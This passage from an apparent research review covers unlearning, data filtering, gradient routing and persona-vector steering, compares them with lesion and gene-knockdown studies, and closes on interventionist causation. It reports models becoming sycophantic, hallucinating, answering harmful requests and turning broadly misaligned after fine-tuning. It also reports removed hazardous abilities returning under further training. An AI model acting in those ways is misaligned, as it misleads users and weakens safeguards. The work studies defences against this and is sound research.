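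The conclusion about the digit is less certain. A model restored to the state of never having learned it should score about 1, but these models scored under 0.3. Something in them hindered relearning, as in the last row of the table for Example B, where the stored weight is intact. Gradient ascent's perfect score of 0.000 comes from a generator that no longer produced any digits.

Every figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement. All the ratios in a column have the same reference run in the denominator, so an unusual reference run would have shifted all the methods in the same direction. Retraining several references for each dataset would show how much of the contrast is noise. The experiment is valuable mainly for its design, which allows a ratio to come out above or below 1.

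### Imitating the reference from different starting weights

Rupa and Andy's imitator started from weights that had memorised the secrets. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether the starting weights matter. They first trained a model that had learned the unwanted material to imitate one that never had. Even with this ideal target, the lost ability came back after a few steps of fine-tuning.

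They then trained a new student, starting from random weights, on the outputs of an *unlearned* model. The student learned the wanted behaviour but not the suppressed ability. An unlearned model's outputs contain little of what it suppresses, so a student without the old weights has almost nothing to learn it from. In terms of Example B, training the old model to match the right outputs closes u but may leave v intact, while the new student starts without v.

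Starting from scratch takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to damage the original model's weights with random noise, then train the result to match the unlearned model. More noise makes the removal more durable but increases the compute needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining took and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These results come from small models on synthetic language and arithmetic tasks.

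### Filtering the data

A model trained on filtered data can serve as a reference for a model that never learned the removed material, except for whatever the filter missed, so the question of what unlearning left behind doesn't arise. The largest open test is O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text related to a hazardous area of biology and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

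The filtered models resisted up to about 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material. By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training could resist. The Llama experiment lacked this comparison. If fast recovery after unlearning were due only to general background knowledge, filtered models with the same background should also have learned the missing material quickly. The two studies used different topics, models and training budgets, so their figures can't be compared, but the gap is too wide for background knowledge to plausibly explain it.

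Filtering the training data keeps knowledge out of a model's weights but doesn't remove the model's ability to use that knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into the prompt, the filtered models could use it.

In their medical experiments, Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much less training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest models with token filtering, it would need about 7,000 times less. The effect grew with model size over the range they tested. This trend is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter larger models' training data, but those models could also learn more from each document the filter misses.

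The main drawback of filtering is that the developer has to decide what to leave out before training, and changing that decision requires another training run. Filtering also requires a classifier that catches nearly all of the unwanted material. For some subjects, a filter strict enough to remove every useful hint about a dangerous technique may also remove much of the ordinary science around it.

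### Training a capability into removable weights

Gradient routing keeps the unwanted data but controls which weights can learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Gradient Routing*. The developer sets aside some weights before training and labels some of the unwanted data. During training,

on labelled data: only the set-aside weights change

on all other data: every weight can change

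Once training is finished, the developer deletes the set-aside weights. In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on children's stories and routed the stories about forests in this way. After they deleted the weights and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair it, the model had largely lost its ability to write about forests. Further training restored that ability less easily than it does after conventional unlearning.

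The deletion is an ablation, like removing an attention head, but it is more informative than usual because training has prevented the capability from forming elsewhere. Boglioni and colleagues used the same principle to plant facts in known weights. Hase and colleagues had to search for where an ordinary model stored a fact, and they found that the location did not predict where an edit would work.

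A small calculation shows why routing might tolerate labelling errors better than filtering does. It is an illustration and not a published result. Take Example A's model, (w1 + w2)·x with target 2x, and suppose that learning this target is the unwanted skill. Let w1 be the removable weight. The developer labels 90% of the unwanted examples and misses 10%. All the examples change w1, but only the missed ones change w2, so w2 grows at a tenth of the speed of w1. Both start at zero and stop when they add up to 2:

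w1 = 2/1.1 = 1.82 and w2 = 0.2/1.1 = 0.18

Deleting w1 leaves an output of 0.18x and an error of 3.31, compared with 4 for a model that has learned nothing. With filtering, the model trains on only the missed 10% of the skill's examples. It learns more slowly, but nothing else reduces the error, so with enough training it reaches an output of 2x and an error of 0. With routing, w1 has already learned most of the skill from the labelled examples, so the missed ones leave little error for w2 to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They found that routing localised capabilities even when they labelled only a limited part of the relevant data.

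Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with deliberate labelling errors in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Their variant of gradient routing, Selective Gradient Masking, lets the target data update only the removable weights. They used it to remove one language from a small bilingual model and biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. When the labels contained errors, it removed more of the target for a given loss of other abilities than either data filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing. In the biology test, the model needed seven times as many steps of further training as an RMU model to regain normal performance on biology.

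Routing, like filtering, requires someone to choose the capability before training, and the shared weights learn less from labelled texts that also contain harmless material. But one training run gives the developer two models, since the version with the set-aside weights still has the capability. The developer can then compare a model with and without a skill while keeping all other weights the same, which neither ablation in an ordinary model nor retraining allows. The shared weights did develop alongside the deleted ones, though, so the reduced model isn't quite what training without the data would have produced. The language models in these experiments are also far smaller than the ones companies now release, and a skill that draws on many general abilities may be harder to confine than a language or a school subject.

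## One trait direction applied during generation or during fine-tuning

Gradient routing assigns a capability to chosen weights before training. For character traits such as sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing with whatever they think), researchers more often look for a direction in a trained model's activations that goes with the trait. They can weaken the trait by subtracting this direction while the model writes an answer. They can also weaken it by adding the direction during fine-tuning on data that would normally teach the trait, then leaving it out afterwards. Adding the direction has this effect because the weights change in response to it during fine-tuning.

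### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced these directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, applied their recipe to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 28 layers. For a trait they call "evil", it has four steps:

1. The model answers questions that invite the trait, once under an instruction to be an evil assistant and once under an instruction to be a helpful one.
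2. A second language model scores every answer for evil from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a pair if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores less.
3. They average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, separately for each layer.
4. They subtract one average from the other:

v = mean activation on evil answers − mean activation on the other answers

Steering then adds c·v to the activation h at a chosen layer, at every token. A positive coefficient c should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. Since v contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers, steering with it may also affect behaviour that has little to do with the trait.

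### Why adding the vector during training lowers the trait

Preventative steering is the name for adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Like Singh and colleagues' clamping, it supplies part of what the model would otherwise have to learn. A model with a single number shows what follows (it is an illustration and not a published result). Let b be the level of the trait that the weights produce, starting at 0, and suppose that a level of 4 fits the fine-tuning data best. If the researcher adds s during training, the loss is ½(4 − b − s)² and gradient flow gives

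db/dτ = 4 − b − s

With s = 0, b initially grows at a rate of 4 and ends at 4. With s = 3, the model is at level 3 before any weight changes, so b initially grows at a rate of only 1 and ends at 1. When the researcher removes the vector, the level drops to 1.

| Intervention | Level in training | b after training | Level in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Subtract 3 during generation | 4 | 4 | 1 |
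| Add 3 during training | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 6 during training | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Subtract 3 during training | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Hold the level at 0 during training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reversal requires the vector to be present when training computes the gradient. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use steering vectors to teach a behaviour. Their model writes answers under various amounts of steering, and reinforcement learning then trains the unsteered model to favour the answers that earned the most reward. In the toy model, s would be 0 during the update, so the weights would have to produce the behaviour without the vector.

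Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 evil answers and computed the cosine between v and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations at layer 20. A positive cosine means that training pushes the activations towards the trait. Before fine-tuning, the average cosine was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with 2v added. After fine-tuning, the model scored 91.7 for evil when trained without steering and 33.3 when trained with it. With a milder version of the data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3.

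Adding a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and adding a sycophancy vector left 95%. These results count against the explanation that the model learns to be evil only when something unusual is present in its activations, because in that case any added vector should work as a cue.

### Overshooting

*Persona Vectors* and later papers describe preventative steering as explaining the trait away. The vector already accounts for the data's evil content, so the weights have less to learn from it. This is the row with s = 3, and it is only part of what happens in Qwen. According to Grant and colleagues, the loss on the evil data was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75, close to where the push along v changed sign. If explaining away were enough, a coefficient near 0.75 should have prevented most of the learning. But the fine-tuned model still scored 63.3 at a coefficient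 of 1, and lowering the score to 2.8 took a coefficient of 9. At the usual coefficient of 2, the loss was slightly higher than with no vector.

Strong steering therefore works more like the row with s = 6, in which the model has too much of the trait during training and the weights learn to counteract it. After fine-tuning with steering, the model's activations without the vector were further from the evil direction than the original model's. Steering also removed existing evil. When Grant and colleagues continued to fine-tune an evil model on evil data, adding the vector left its score 61.0 points lower than continuing without it. In Chen and Arditi's *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), adding the vector during fine-tuning on correct medical answers reduced sycophancy and hallucination (stating made-up information as fact) to about zero, below their levels in the original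 model.

Overshooting can interfere with learning a harmless habit from the same data. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals after ordinary fine-tuning but only 50.8% after fine-tuning with 2v added.

Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient without adding any vector. At every layer, they either removed the gradient's component along v or forced it to push towards or away from the trait. Forcing it away from the trait reduced the model's score after one pass through the evil data from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards the trait raised the score after training on normal data from 0 to 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had no effect, which is good evidence that the sign of the push matters, although forcing it towards the trait also made the model much less coherent.

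Removing the component altogether left the score at 89.6, so the model could evidently become evil without any training signal along v. Other directions may have carried the trait, or later layers may have learned to respond more strongly to existing activations. This would explain why the steered model still scored 33.3 even though its activations had moved away from the evil direction.

### Comparing the two kinds of steering

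In the toy model, subtracting 3 during generation and adding 3 during training lead to the same trait level, but they may have different effects on what else the model has learned. Chen and Arditi tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training data ends, with 20 rewordings of each. Hallucination increased, because training on unfamiliar facts also makes a model more likely to state things it hasn't learned.

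They then adjusted each kind of steering until hallucination returned to its original level. Fine-tuning alone had raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Subtracting the hallucination vector from the fine-tuned model during generation reduced accuracy to 37%, while adding the vector during fine-tuning (preventative steering) left it at 79%. Subtraction also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and preventative steering did not. Because both methods reached the same level of hallucination on the same task, these results are better evidence about their side effects than separate scores would be. Subtraction may have reduced accuracy more because the fine-tuned model uses the same direction to state the new facts as to make things up, so subtracting it suppresses both.

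Preventative steering did less well in an audit by Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, with steering coefficients from 0 to 3. Fine-tuning without steering raised the two traits from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. The table gives the results at a coefficient of 3 and the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that the models answered after fine-tuning on the hallucination data.

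| Model | Sycophancy, steered | Hallucination, steered | Harmful requests answered, unsteered | Harmful requests answered, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector affected refusals much more than hallucination. At a coefficient of 1.25, most of the change in refusals had already happened, but all three models still scored above 96% for hallucination. Tang and colleagues suspect that the vector partly undid damage from the fine-tuning data, which had made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. The two Qwen models still complied with at least a quarter of a second set of unsafe prompts. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects on safety, and on Llama it raised the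 share of HarmBench requests that the model answered from 8.2% to 11.9%.

When Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors from the *original* models during generation, both traits fell below 6% on every model. These scores are far lower than those from preventative steering, but the original models had much less of either trait to begin with, so the audit doesn't show what subtraction would have done to the fine-tuned models. Llama's low hallucination score is also misleading, because subtracting that vector reduced the coherence of its answers to 40%. Each result comes from a single run without a confidence interval, so small differences between coefficients mean little.

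Grant and colleagues, who also steered one layer, independently found a weak effect on hallucination. They reduced it only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and barely at all in a smaller Qwen model. In the smaller model, the push along the hallucination vector was already slightly away from the trait before they added anything, so there was no push towards the trait to reverse. Chen and Arditi had more success, possibly because they steered every layer or because they used true facts instead of answers written to show hallucination.

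### Subtracting the vector during training

Subtracting a trait direction works during generation, but the toy model predicts that it will backfire during fine-tuning, because the weights then have to produce 7 to reach 4. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) observed such an effect in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. Their vector is the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers.

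When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice without steering, 24.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Subtracting the vector during training raised the figure to 49.7%. The increase appeared with all three seeds, while random vectors of the same length left misalignment at 15.5 to 19.4%, so disturbing the activations was not enough to cause it.

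Removing the direction from a finished model has the opposite effect. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the same kind of advice and removed its misalignment direction during generation, which lowered misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing random directions made no difference, and neither did removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code, so the result applies only to the direction found in the model trained on advice.

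### Projecting a direction out during fine-tuning

Subtraction backfires in training because the weights can make up for a fixed offset. Projection leaves them nothing to make up for. If v has length 1, it replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

so the component along v is zero, however much of it the weights produce. The gradient along v is zero too, since changing that component no longer affects the output. This is the last row of the toy table.

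Casademunt and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes CAFT as ablating chosen concept directions from the residual stream during fine-tuning. Developers find these directions with interpretability tools and stop ablating them before testing the model. Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The fine-tuning data stayed the same, so the difference came from how the models generalised from it.

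CAFT can also act as preventative steering by accident. If the original model's activations have a component of −2 along the trait direction, setting it to zero adds 2, which supplies some of the trait. A drop in misalignment after CAFT could therefore come from blocking the direction, supplying the trait, or both. Zero is as arbitrary a value here as in ordinary ablation.

Other tests of CAFT have been less favourable. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared ways of teaching a model a wanted trait without an unwanted one that occurs in the same data, for example answering in French without becoming misaligned. Averaged over nine combinations of model and data, CAFT balanced the two goals less well than preventative steering, though the confidence intervals are wide. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied CAFT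 at a model's middle layer to remove the traces that fine-tuning leaves in its activations, but this weakened them only modestly.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between projecting out a direction during generation and doing so during fine-tuning. Nadaf took the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and, before any harmful fine-tuning, extracted a small group of directions that separate reckless from cautious speakers.

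| Directions projected out | Misaligned answers when projected out during fine-tuning | Share of misalignment removed when projected out during generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | – |
| Reckless or cautious speaker | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| The same number of random directions | 27.5% | −1.6% |

Projecting out the directions during fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, while projecting them out in an already misaligned model removed about a third of it. But the first model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf suggests that reckless advice on one subject may already be part of the broader trait, in which case no intervention could remove one and keep the other. Alternatively, the projection may have removed something the model needs to portray any bad adviser. The experiment shows that this fine-tuning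 run depended on the directions, but not that they are specific to broad misalignment.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports less collateral damage with a milder constraint, which discourages fine-tuning from strengthening a chosen set of internal features but does not remove them. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the models worse at the task they were learning. With prolonged fine-tuning, however, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. Copying returned in much the same way when Şahin and colleagues penalised induction heads but still rewarded copying.

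### Producing a trait and acquiring it

Steering a finished model tests whether a direction helps to *produce* a trait, because the weights stay the same. Nadaf's positive result is particularly clear. Adding his directions to the original 14-billion-parameter model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. Steering during fine-tuning tests whether a direction affects how a model *acquires* the trait. Grant and colleagues' evil vector does, since steering in the opposite direction along it changed what the model learned.

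A direction can pass both tests without being the only route to the trait. Nadaf's model stayed mostly misaligned when the directions were removed after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have relied on them at first and then built other routes, somewhat as the model in Example B needed its temporary aid to begin learning but not later. Nadaf points out that the projection may be less effective during generation, and self-repair could also hide part of its effect. Projecting the directions out of copies saved at different stages of fine-tuning would help show whether the model gradually depends on them less.

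Whether training moves a model along a trait direction also depends on how much of the model it can change. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code through a small adapter, its activations moved towards the misalignment direction and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same code, the activations moved the other way and 0.3% of answers were misaligned. The data and starting weights alone therefore did not determine whether this model acquired the trait. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter relies on a trait the model already has, whereas full fine-tuning can learn insecure coding separately. They did not find the same pattern in smaller models.

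## Temporary and permanent removal in brains and genes

Projecting trait directions out during Nadaf's fine-tuning run had a larger effect than projecting them out of the finished model. Neuroscientists and geneticists, from whom interpretability papers borrow words like "ablation" and "knockout", often see the opposite, with brief removal doing more damage than permanent removal. The explanation depends on what the rest of the animal does afterward.

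### A skill that survives a lesion but not a drug

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The rats needed their motor cortex to learn this, but trained rats could still do it, with the same individual movements, after the researchers destroyed their motor cortex. Much like the temporary aid in Example B, motor cortex mattered for learning but not afterwards.

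Some of the same researchers then tried switching the motor cortex off briefly. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. They estimated that the drug directly affected a far smaller volume than the earlier lesions had removed, yet the rats' performance collapsed. One rat did badly even though it received the weakest dose, but it performed normally when tested ten days after the researchers later destroyed its motor cortex.

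Otchy and colleagues found the same conflict in zebra finches, which learn a fixed courtship song. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which is thought to time the song. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, which began singing again two days later, with songs much as before. Five birds with muscimol in Nif usually sang within 20 minutes, but produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of a young bird just starting to learn. Their syllable lengths resembled those of birds without a working HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect on the song, so leakage into HVC probably didn't cause the disruption.

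Otchy and colleagues recorded activity in HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four of eleven birds, and the times below come from those four.

| Time after the lesion | Song | Activity in HVC |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Singing stops | Activity between songs drops sharply |
| About 1.3 hours | Singing resumes, with some songs badly degraded | The pattern during songs is very different from before |
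| Following hours | Gradual recovery | Activity between songs recovers, with a time constant of 3.4 hours |
| Second day | Reliably back to normal | The earlier pattern during songs has largely returned |
| Third day | Normal | The remaining difference is no larger than ordinary drift |

HVC's activity changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif, so the current itself is unlikely to have caused the disturbance. Practice is unlikely to explain the recovery, because the birds with lesions on both sides hadn't sung at all before their normal songs returned, and in the recorded birds the timing of HVC's activity recovered mostly overnight.

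Otchy and colleagues think that HVC's neurons adjusted to the loss of input from Nif. In their simulation, each group of neurons triggered the next. Without Nif, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, and the sequence slowed or stopped early. When the simulated neurons adjusted their thresholds to restore their usual activity, the sequence recovered. As the simulation predicted, real birds sang more slowly and broke off more songs soon after the lesion, but other mechanisms could have the same effect.

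An area is *permissive* for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the area's activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it. An *instructive* area contributes information or computation that isn't available elsewhere. On this account, Nif is permissive for adult song but may still be instructive for learning. According to *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables*, inactivating Nif while a young bird hears its tutor interferes with the bird's ability to copy the song.

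There is good evidence of a downstream disturbance in the finches, but in the rats it is inferred from the similar pattern of results, because nobody had yet mapped the circuits that produce the lever presses. The duration of the silencing may also matter. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond pulses of light on Nif's nerve endings in HVC did not measurably disrupt the song in four birds, though the light changed HVC's activity under anaesthesia.

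The rat results also don't show that motor cortex is merely permissive for skilled movement in general. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that briefly silencing the cortex stopped animals from reaching for a food pellet. It suggests that reaching to an exact position may need the cortex even though a timed lever press doesn't, but also that the different removal methods could explain the disagreement. Permanent lesions in animals trained on the pellet task would help decide between these explanations.

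### When another circuit takes over

An animal can also recover because a different part of its brain does the job. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes a well-studied case in monkeys. Two areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that produce saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes. Permanent damage to only one area causes a temporary deficit, but damage to both causes a lasting one. This suggested that there are two independent pathways, either of which is enough to produce saccades.

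If the pathways were independent, switching off the superior colliculus should not stop the frontal eye field from moving the eyes. Researchers tested this by temporarily inactivating the colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and electrically stimulating the frontal eye field. In about half the cases they could not produce a saccade, and in the rest, where the eyes landed varied more than usual. Bell and Bultitude conclude that one area can compensate for the other, but only after a delay.

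That is plausible, but Otchy and colleagues' explanation would also fit the lidocaine result. The brainstem circuits may have needed the colliculus's usual input to respond to the frontal eye field, and may have adjusted to losing that input after a permanent lesion. The lasting deficit after damage to both areas shows that a monkey without a colliculus depends on its frontal eye field, but not how much the frontal eye field contributed before the damage.

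Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex, V1, in three stages:

1. They silenced V1 on about a third of trials. The mice did much worse on those trials.
2. They silenced V1 throughout every session for six days. By the first full day, the mice had largely recovered.
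3. They went back to silencing V1 on a third of trials. The deficit returned on the first day.

If a downstream area had adjusted to working without V1, the mice should have coped with the silencing in stage 3. If that adjustment had worn off while V1 was active between sessions, the mice should also have started each stage 2 session badly, and they didn't. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and is the route mice normally use, but that mice can learn to use another. But continuous light reduced V1's activity by only 76% on average, so the mice might have learned to make better use of the remaining activity.

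Recovery from a lesion is therefore a poor test of whether an area was permissive. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) make this point about hearing in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* An animal may recover because it gets over the surgery, its neurons adjust, it relearns the task, or it finds another way to solve it. Rewarding correct answers while an area is silenced can also teach the animal a new strategy.

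### Knockdown and knockout in zebrafish

Geneticists noticed a similar conflict when they compared two ways of removing a gene's product. A *knockout* permanently changes the animal's DNA so that the gene no longer works. A *knockdown* leaves the DNA intact and temporarily reduces the amount of working RNA or protein. In zebrafish, researchers usually do this by injecting a very early embryo with a morpholino. This synthetic molecule binds to the gene's messenger RNA, the copy from which the cell makes the protein, and blocks its use.

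Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, made mutants for more than 20 genes. For ten of these genes, the mutants lacked the defects that earlier papers had reported after knockdown. *Genotype to Phenotype* (Salanga and Salanga, 2021) reports that only three mutant lines clearly matched the earlier results. *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype* cites Kok and colleagues' overall finding that about 80% of knockdown defects did not appear in mutants.

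Kok and colleagues suspected that the morpholinos had off-target effects, harming the embryos by acting on something other than the intended gene. Morpholinos can, for example, trigger a general pathway for cell death. A standard check is to supply the missing RNA and see whether the embryo recovers, but this check can mislead. Law and Sargent had published defects from knocking down the gene *pak4*, and supplying the RNA had corrected them. When they later knocked the gene out, the fish were normal and fertile (*The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, 2014).

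The other explanation is genetic compensation, in which a mutant makes more of other gene products that can replace the missing one. The best-known example is *egfl7*, a gene involved in building blood vessels. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* reports severe blood-vessel defects after knockdown but very mild ones in mutants. The mutants made more of a group of related proteins called Emilins, while the knockdown embryos did not.

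The researchers also injected the morpholino into the mutants. Since the mutants had no working *egfl7* left to block, the two explanations predict different results:

| Embryos injected with the morpholino | If the defect is off-target | If mutants compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Defect | Defect |
| *egfl7* mutants | Defect | Little or no defect |

The injected mutants had few or no defects. This is strong evidence that the knockdown had shown a real effect of losing *egfl7*, and that the mutants had adapted to the loss. The evidence doesn't extend to *pak4* or the other genes for which the two methods give different results. Each explanation is right for some genes, and the 80% figure doesn't show how often each applies.

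Two equally permanent knockouts of a gene can have different effects, because compensation doesn't always depend on the loss of the protein or on that loss being permanent. Salanga and Salanga describe later zebrafish experiments in which compensation was triggered when the cell destroyed faulty messenger RNA from the mutated gene. Supplying normal RNA did not stop the compensation, but deleting the whole gene, or the stretch of DNA that switches it on, prevented it because the cell then made no faulty RNA to destroy.

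Other cases of compensation do depend on the loss of the protein. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) gives the example of RPL22, a protein that normally limits production of a closely related one. Mice without RPL22 make more of the related protein, which substitutes for it. The paper also reports that timing can matter. Removing the gene *Rb1* from resting mouse cells lets them start dividing again, but cells from mice that have always lacked *Rb1* stay at rest, at least partly because another protein has increased.

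### How researchers changed their experiments

Geneticists now treat a knockdown on its own as weak evidence. *Reverse Genetics in Zebrafish* (2016) called for guidelines that require defined mutants. *Consensus guidelines for the use and interpretation of angiogenesis assays* describes one set of community rules, under which researchers should use several morpholinos against the same gene, run rescue experiments and test different doses. Mutants can also be misleading, because the organism may compensate for the lost gene or the damaged gene may still produce a working product.

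Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues (2020), in *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes*, developed a test that avoids some of these problems. They alter only the short stretch of the gene that the morpholino binds to, which doesn't code for protein, so the gene should work normally but resist the morpholino. Any defect the morpholino still causes in these fish must be off-target.

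Researchers can also test whether a related gene is compensating for a missing one by removing both. Zebrafish without the gene *bag3* have normal hearts and muscles, and they express more of a related gene, *bag2*. Salanga and Salanga report that knocking down *bag2* in these mutants caused the defects seen after *bag3* knockdown. They used a morpholino for this knockdown as well, so the result needs the usual controls. Evidence from mice doesn't rely on morpholinos. Mice lacking two of their three *Cyclin D* genes had minor defects, and only in tissues that failed to increase expression of the third.

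When a brain structure is damaged on one side, the same structure on the other side may compensate. *Recovery of Impaired Songs Following Unilateral But Not Bilateral Lesions* reports that finches recovered most of their song within 15 days of losing the song area Uva on one side. Finches that lost it on both sides still sang badly at 35 days. Testing only at 35 days would have made one Uva look unimportant, and testing only on the first day would have missed the recovery. Neuroscientists therefore follow the same animals over time and, where they can, compare temporary with permanent removal.

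### Where the comparison with networks fails

A brain keeps changing after a lesion, but a network's weights stay the same until someone resumes training, so without further training an "acute" and a "permanent" ablation of a network are the same experiment. Self-repair in language models happens within a single run, which makes it closer to whatever the rest of a brain can do in the first moments after an area goes silent than to HVC's recovery over several days.

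Fine-tuning after an ablation resembles practice, because it lowers the loss on particular examples, but HVC recovered without practice. A closer equivalent to HVC's recovery would be to rescale the later layers' activations to their usual average and spread after the ablation, without training on the task. If performance came back, the missing component had probably been permissive. Mean ablation partly tests whether a component is permissive, because it keeps the component's average output, whereas muscimol is more like zero ablation.

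Genetic compensation is an even looser analogy. An optimiser responds to a higher loss, but in Salanga and Salanga's main examples, zebrafish cells responded to faulty RNA whether or not the fish needed the protein.

"Off-target" also covers two problems that are easier to separate in a network. An intervention can disturb parts that depend on its target, or it can act directly on something other than its target. Ablating one attention head can cause the first problem by disturbing later layers, as silencing Nif disturbed HVC, but not the second, which occurs when a morpholino binds to the wrong molecule. Unlearning by fine-tuning can cause both.

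The biggest practical difference is that researchers can copy a network exactly. Biologists have to compare different animals, or test one animal before and after a change it may not recover from. With a network, researchers can ablate a head in one copy, retrain another without it, and test both against the original on the same inputs. They can also restore the missing part at any point. Restoring x1 in Example A after long retraining made the model worse. But after six days of learning to manage without V1, Quintana and colleagues' mice still did well on trials with V1 active, which suggests they had kept both routes and could switch between them.

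## When an interventionist account of causation applies

A morpholino may block the intended gene and also kill cells. If the embryo then develops badly, the dying cells could be the reason, so the experiment doesn't show what the gene does. On James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if a suitable manipulation of X would change Y, and a morpholino that also kills cells is not a suitable manipulation of the gene. Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* explains what makes a manipulation suitable, and his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, compares his conditions with other proposals.

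### Woodward's four conditions

A manipulation I of X counts as an intervention with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I alone sets the value of X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
2. I affects Y only through X. A drug trial fails this condition if patients recover because they expect the pill to work.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route that bypasses X also influences I. Suppose an experimenter sets a barometer's needle by hand but always matches it to the air pressure. The needle will still predict storms, although it doesn't cause them.
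4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for those that lie between X and Y.

The account doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the manipulation. Changing the moon's pull on the sea would mean moving another massive body, whose own gravity would also affect the tides, so condition 2 would fail. Woodward still accepts that the moon's pull causes the tides, because Newton's theory predicts what they would do if only that pull changed.

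The conditions use causal words such as "affects", so they can't reduce causation to something simpler, and Woodward doesn't claim they do. But an experimenter can check the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y.

Pearl defines interventions through mechanisms instead. He describes a system with one equation per variable and assumes that a researcher can replace one equation while leaving the others as they were. This property is modularity. Take a system with

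h = 3x

y = 2h + x

For x = 1, y is 7. The intervention do(h = 0) replaces the first equation with h = 0 and keeps the second, so y becomes 1.

In a finished network, modularity holds by construction, because each layer's weights stay the same whatever a researcher does to earlier layers. Self-repair changes the outputs of later layers but not the functions they compute, so it is compatible with modularity. Retraining is not compatible with modularity if the mechanisms are the components of the finished model. When a researcher blocks one head from the start of training, other heads may learn to compute something else.

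### Setting an activation and changing a concept

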